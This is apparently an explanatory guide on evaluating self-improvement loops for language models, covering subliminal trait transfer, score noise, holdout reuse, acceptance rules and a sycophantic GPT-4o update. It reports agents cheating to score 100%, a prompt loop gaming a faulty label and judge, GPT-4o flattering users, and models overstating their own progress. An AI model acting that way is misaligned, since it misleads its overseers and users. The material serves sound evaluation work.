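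Ordinary filtering doesn't solve the problem, because there may be nothing visible to remove. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that neither paraphrasing the data nor freezing some of the student's layers worked reliably. Methods that target the hidden signal have had more success. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the transfer depends mostly on a few tokens where teachers with different traits would make different predictions, and that excluding these tokens from training mostly prevents it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that detects and blocks the transfer without harming task performance, and also shows that animal preferences can pass through eight new kinds of training task.

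Using data from an unrelated model is the simplest protection, though perhaps not a complete one. Vo and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which ordinary text carried a trait between different architectures. But in a self-improvement loop, the policy and the model that generates its training data are almost always related. Restarting each round from the original weights doesn't help, since every student in the ten-generation chain started from those weights. A team should therefore test a model for unwanted behaviour under several system prompts before using it to generate training data. If the model fails, the team should discard all its outputs, including the correct ones.

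## Deciding whether to keep a round, and when to stop

After each round, a team can keep the new policy or revert to the saved copy of the old one. If outside checks show that the judge now accepts more wrong answers, the team can refresh the judge. If it has too few checks to tell, it can buy more outside labels. It can also stop the loop. Each choice depends on whether a difference in test scores is real, and differences of a few points are often due to chance.

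### How far luck can move a test score

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the accuracy that an unlimited supply of similar questions would give. For an accuracy p on n independent questions,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n).

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 11 points with 19 questions, 5 points with 100 and 1.4 points with 1,319, the size of the maths test set that Zhou used as a hidden anchor. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. A measured score falls within two standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time, so with 19 questions it is hard to distinguish a policy that is right half the time from one that is right 70% of the time.

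Luck matters more when a team picks the best of many candidates. If 50 equally good candidates had independent errors on 100 questions, the top scorer would score, on average, about 11 points above its true accuracy. Checkpoints from one training run tend to succeed on the same questions, which makes the effect smaller, but the winner's score is still likely to be too high. The team should test the winner again on new questions before reporting a gain.

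The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. A test with 100 problems in five wordings each has 500 rows, for which the formula gives 2.2 points. If the policy always gets all five wordings right or all five wrong, the real figure is 5 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for grouped questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40–60% too small. It also compares two sets of answers from the same model, a check that any team could copy. If a team's procedure often rates one set better than the other, its other verdicts are unreliable.

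### Comparing two policies on the same questions

Suppose the old policy answers 240 of 400 questions correctly and the new one answers 256, a rise from 60% to 64%. If each policy had been tested on a different set of 400 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 3.4 points, so a 4-point rise could easily be due to chance.

Because both policies answered the same questions, the team can count only those on which they differ, as in the earlier comparison of two judges. If the new policy won 28 of these and the old one 12, luck would be an unlikely explanation for the 4-point rise. If the split were 68 to 52, the rise would still be 4 points, but luck alone would produce one at least that large about 9% of the time.

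*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. If a team treats the scores of two typical models near 50% accuracy as independent, the gap between them must reach 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing the results by question lowers this threshold to 8 points. If the team also averages over several answers per question, the threshold falls to between 2 and 4 points.

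Averaging several answers per question helps because it reduces the error that comes from which answers the model happens to sample. It doesn't reduce the error that comes from which questions happen to be in the test. In one comparison of two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, the error from the questions was only about a sixth as large as the error from sampling, so averaging 36 answers per question would cut the total error to about a quarter. Wang studied only tests with right and wrong answers, so the reduction may differ for essays or advice.

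A steady training curve can also give false confidence. Every point on the curve is measured on the same questions, so the curve can't show how much the scores would differ on another set.

### How reuse wears out a test set

A held-out test gives a fair estimate only if nothing about the policy depends on it. Each time a team uses the results to choose a checkpoint, a prompt or the next round's data, some information about the test leaks into the policy.

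Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this on data with nothing to learn. They gave 20,000 examples random labels and 10,000 random features each, then split the examples into a training half and a held-out half. They looked for features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and combined 500 of them into a simple classifier.

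The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out half, although no classifier could beat 50% on new data. The standard error with 10,000 examples is only half a point, so error bars around the score did not come close to 50%. The classifier combined 500 chosen features, each of which had, by luck, matched the held-out labels slightly better than chance.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from the held-out data. A program compares the training score with the held-out score. If the two are close, it reports only that. If they aren't, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the analyst needs new data.

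A plain keep-or-reject decision also reveals very little about the test. Ten such decisions have 1,024 possible outcomes, so if the loop learns nothing else from the test, the results can steer it to at most 1,024 different candidates by the eleventh round. The test stays valid if it is strict enough to hold for all of those candidates at once.

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) base an acceptance rule called REUSE on this argument. It counts each candidate's wins and losses against the current system, as in the example above, and returns to the loop only which candidate, if any, was accepted. The rule requires stronger evidence as the number of rounds, earlier acceptances and candidates per round increases.

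With one candidate per round and a 5% risk of any false acceptance in the whole run, a first-round result must have a probability below 1.25% of arising by luck. By the fourth round, after two acceptances, the limit is about 0.007%. If the two policies differ on 40 questions, the new one needs to win 28 of them in the first round and 33 in the fourth. (These figures leave out a share of the error budget that the full method spends on estimating the size of the gains.)

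Sun and colleagues tested REUSE in a loop where a language model edited a conventional classifier for 200 rounds, with a fixed test set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. Under other rules, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements, while under REUSE all of them were. Final accuracy was within 0.04 points of the best alternatives, so the false acceptances had very little effect on accuracy in this task. The main benefit of REUSE was a trustworthy record of which changes had helped. Many teams will not have 2,000 labelled examples for a harder task, and with fewer, REUSE would reject many real but small gains.

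False acceptances did more damage in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026), where the loops edited the prompts, tools and memory around a fixed language model. The simplest rule keeps any change that raises the score. On average, 45.59% of the changes it accepted brought no real improvement, compared with 2.78% for TRUST, the paper's statistical rule. The largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 5 points under the simple rule and less than 0.1 under TRUST.

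TRUST lets the team choose a loss that it can tolerate, such as half a point, and accepts a change once there is enough evidence against a larger loss. This keeps some useful changes that a stricter test would reject. But ten tolerated losses of half a point would add up to five points, so the team should also compare the latest version with the original.

*TAME* (2026) shows that such guarantees also differ in what they cover. Some limit the risk of each decision, TRUST limits the expected share of harmful changes among those accepted, and REUSE covers every acceptance in a run. With a 5% risk per decision, 20 independent tests of useless changes carry a 64% chance of accepting at least one.

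### A prompt-rewriting loop in production

Statistical tests can't help if the labels or the scoring program are wrong. Wahi's field report of September 2026, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes loops that rewrote prompts for contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. As described earlier, one of them raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% without improving the detection of defects.

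In another loop, a fault in the data import inverted a label, so a contract without required tax clauses counted as compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses and lost marks for it. The loop then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which improved the agent's agreement with the label but made it worse at the job.

A third failure came from the scoring program. The loop replaced a judge's whole marking scheme with a placeholder, after which the judge's replies no longer contained scores the program could read, so the program silently gave everything a 3 out of 5. That happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's original scores, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop kept the change.

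Some agents also found the answers in their environment and scored 100%. Wahi now adds to each test suite a case that agents can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

An anchor therefore needs checks too. After any large change in score, someone should read the cases whose results changed, including those where the policy conflicts with the label. Someone reading the tax case would have found the fault before the loop deleted the rules.

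#### Six attempts to improve a judge

Wahi also tried six versions of a judge's prompt for rating 54 code repositories from 1 to 5.

| Version | Change | Exact matches with the reference score | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original marking scheme | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to reduce leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in backend code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
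| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in frontend code | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Asking the judge for its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9% with the same marking scheme. Wahi concludes that fixing the order of output works better than adding instructions, because a judge that gives its score first can only justify it afterwards.

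The explanation is plausible, but the gain is only five repositories over the weakest earlier version and three over the original prompt. The reference scores are also uncertain, because people scored only 15 of the repositories and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. Other teams can easily test the changed order on their own labelled cases.

#### The acceptance rule and the frozen split

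Wahi's loop checks each proposed change in three steps, starting with the check that takes the least compute. First, a program rejects the change if it breaks a fixed rule, for example by adding more than one example to the prompt. If the change passes, a language model reviews it, but the model can't overrule the program. Finally, the loop applies the change, reruns the training cases and undoes the change if the pass rate falls.

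Over about 50 iterations, the automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the language model's review and then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewing model couldn't predict a change's effect from reading it. In the one run with complete records, writing and reviewing the changes used about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests used about 45 million, so rejecting bad changes before testing them can save many tokens.

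The rule keeps changes that leave the pass rate the same, so useless instructions can accumulate. A held-out set provides some protection against overfitting. The loop splits the cases once, before the first change, and never shows the held-out cases to the models that diagnose failures and write prompts. It reads only the overall held-out pass rate and warns if the training score improves while the held-out score doesn't.

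On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain amounts to two cases, and if only two results changed, both would be improvements a quarter of the time by chance, so this is weaker evidence of a general gain than Wahi believes. Most of the other suites had fewer than 20 cases in total. All the models came from one family, and each pass rate came from a single run, so Wahi's report is more useful as a catalogue of possible failures than as a measure of how common they are.

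### Letting the model decide when it has finished

A team could also leave the decision to the model. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, tried this with six models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model's weights stayed fixed, and its system prompt started empty. The model drafted new prompts, tested them in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either adopted a draft or declared that it had finished.

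Each model had nine runs, usually with a limit of 20 versions. In three runs the model had no goal, in three its goal was to make itself happier, and in three its goal was to make itself better. For the last group, Stroganov tested whether the adopted changes were improvements. The model answered one of its own test questions under the old and new prompts, then judged the two answers without knowing which was which. A preference counted only if it stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

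| Model | Runs in which it declared itself finished (of 9) | New version better | Old version better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and it still didn't stop. The model described one rewrite as a "remarkable evolution", although it had mostly replaced adjectives and headings. GPT-5.1's prompts grew from roughly 800 words to 2,400, and the judge often preferred the shorter answers from earlier versions.

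The Claude models did best, but most of their wins were for their first prompt over no prompt at all. Only six comparisons tested their later changes, of which two favoured the new version, two favoured the old one and two were unclear. They therefore seem to have lost little by stopping early. They also rejected their own drafts much more often, at 72% for Opus compared with only 4% for GPT-4o.

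Stroganov searched 631 notes in which the models explained or evaluated their changes, and found none that mentioned that the result of a single test conversation might be luck. A model's statement that it has improved, or that no further improvement is possible, is therefore weak evidence. The study is small, with three runs for each goal. Each model also judged its own answers, so the comparisons show only whether it could detect a difference. Newer models may be better at judging their own progress, but a team can check with the same blind comparison, preferably using an outside judge.

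### When testers disagree with the metrics

People sometimes notice a problem that no metric covers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI had to decide whether to keep the new version, as developers do after each round of a self-improvement loop, although this was an ordinary product update.

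Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users at the expense of honest or useful answers. It decided to launch because the user results were positive. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company has since called the launch the wrong decision.

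The favourable evidence was less independent of the training than it looked. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests used the same kind of ratings. A model trained to win approval tends to do well in a test of approval, even if its advice gets worse. OpenAI also thought the problem might have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. A team should therefore test the final policy as a whole, even if it has tested each change separately.

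OpenAI said it would now block launches over problems like this, even when A/B tests look good. Testers' doubts shouldn't always decide whether a model launches, since people can also dislike a harmless change of tone, but they can justify a short delay while someone turns them into a test. In this case, the company could have written 200 prompts in which a user proposes a bad idea and counted how often the old and new versions agreed with the user. That count is much easier to weigh against a user rating than a feeling that something is off.

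### When to stop

Several of the loops described earlier stopped improving after two or three rounds. When *Better, Faster* (2026) extended training on medical exam questions from three rounds to five, accuracy with STaR and a similar method rose and then fell. Accuracy with the paper's own method, which gathers more of the difficult examples, kept rising, but by less each round.

A simple stopping rule can keep a useless loop going. Wahi's rule, for example, ends a loop after three iterations without a better training score. If no iteration improves the model and the scores vary at random, the starting model has a one-in-four chance of having the highest of the first four scores, so the loop would continue past the third iteration three times out of four.

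The rule can also stop a useful loop too early. If two policies differ on 10% of questions, a one-point gain reaches twice its standard error only with about 4,000 test questions. A team with a smaller test can run several rounds provisionally, then compare the latest policy with the last one it kept. Three one-point gains are easier to detect together than separately, and the team also uses its test set less often.

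The training data may give an earlier signal to stop. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) uses one score both to weight the training examples and to decide when to stop. It argues that once the model has nothing more to learn from the examples, further training resembles self-distillation, in which a model learns to copy its own outputs. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) suggests stopping a training run partway only if the measurements taken during it are informative. If they are too weak, it suggests recording how the run ended and using that to plan the next one.

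Before the first round, the team should write down whatever rule it chooses and the smallest gain that would justify another round, because it is easy to find a reason to continue after a disappointing result.

### A worked example over four rounds

The numbers in this example are invented. A team starts with a policy that is right 60% of the time and has 2,000 held-out questions with an answer key. A program compares each new policy with the last one the team kept, applies the REUSE limits for one candidate per round, and reports only "keep" or "reject". In every round, experts check a few hundred new answers to other questions to measure how many wrong answers the judge accepts.

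If a round fails and the judge has become less reliable, the team will refresh the judge. If a round fails while the judge is still reliable, the team will stop, because it doesn't consider a gain of less than two points worth another round. The table includes the program's full figures, which the team sees only after the loop has ended.

| Round | Judge's pass rate | Wrong answers accepted | Held-out accuracy | Questions won and lost | Probability by luck (limit) | Decision |
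|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 67% | 25% | 60.0% | – | – | – |
| 1 | 70% | 27% | 63.0% | 150 and 90 | under 0.01% (1.25%) | Keep |
| 2 | 77% | 45% | 63.4% | 104 and 96 | 31% (0.14%) | Revert, buy labels and refresh the judge |
| 3 | 68% | 15% | 66.0% | 155 and 95 | 0.01% (0.035%) | Keep |
| 4 | 69% | 16% | 66.6% | 112 and 100 | 23% (0.007%) | Revert and stop |

In round 2, the judge's pass rate rises by seven points, but the program rejects the new policy. Expert checks show that the judge now accepts 45% of wrong answers, which explains the discrepancy. The team returns to the round 1 policy, buys labels for 1,000 recent answers and retrains the judge on them. It also discards the preference pairs that the old judge labelled in round 2.

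Round 3 starts from the round 1 policy and uses the new judge. Its pass rate is nine points lower than round 2's, although the round 3 policy is the most accurate so far. A team that looked only at the pass rate would have kept the round 2 policy instead.

In round 4, the program rejects the new policy while the judge is still about as reliable as before, so the team stops. The round may still have improved the policy. The measured gain is 0.6 points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 2. Narrowing that range would take a larger test set and would probably not change the decision.

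The team therefore chooses the policy from round 3. Before releasing it, the team has people read a sample of its answers and measures its accuracy again on questions not used in the loop.
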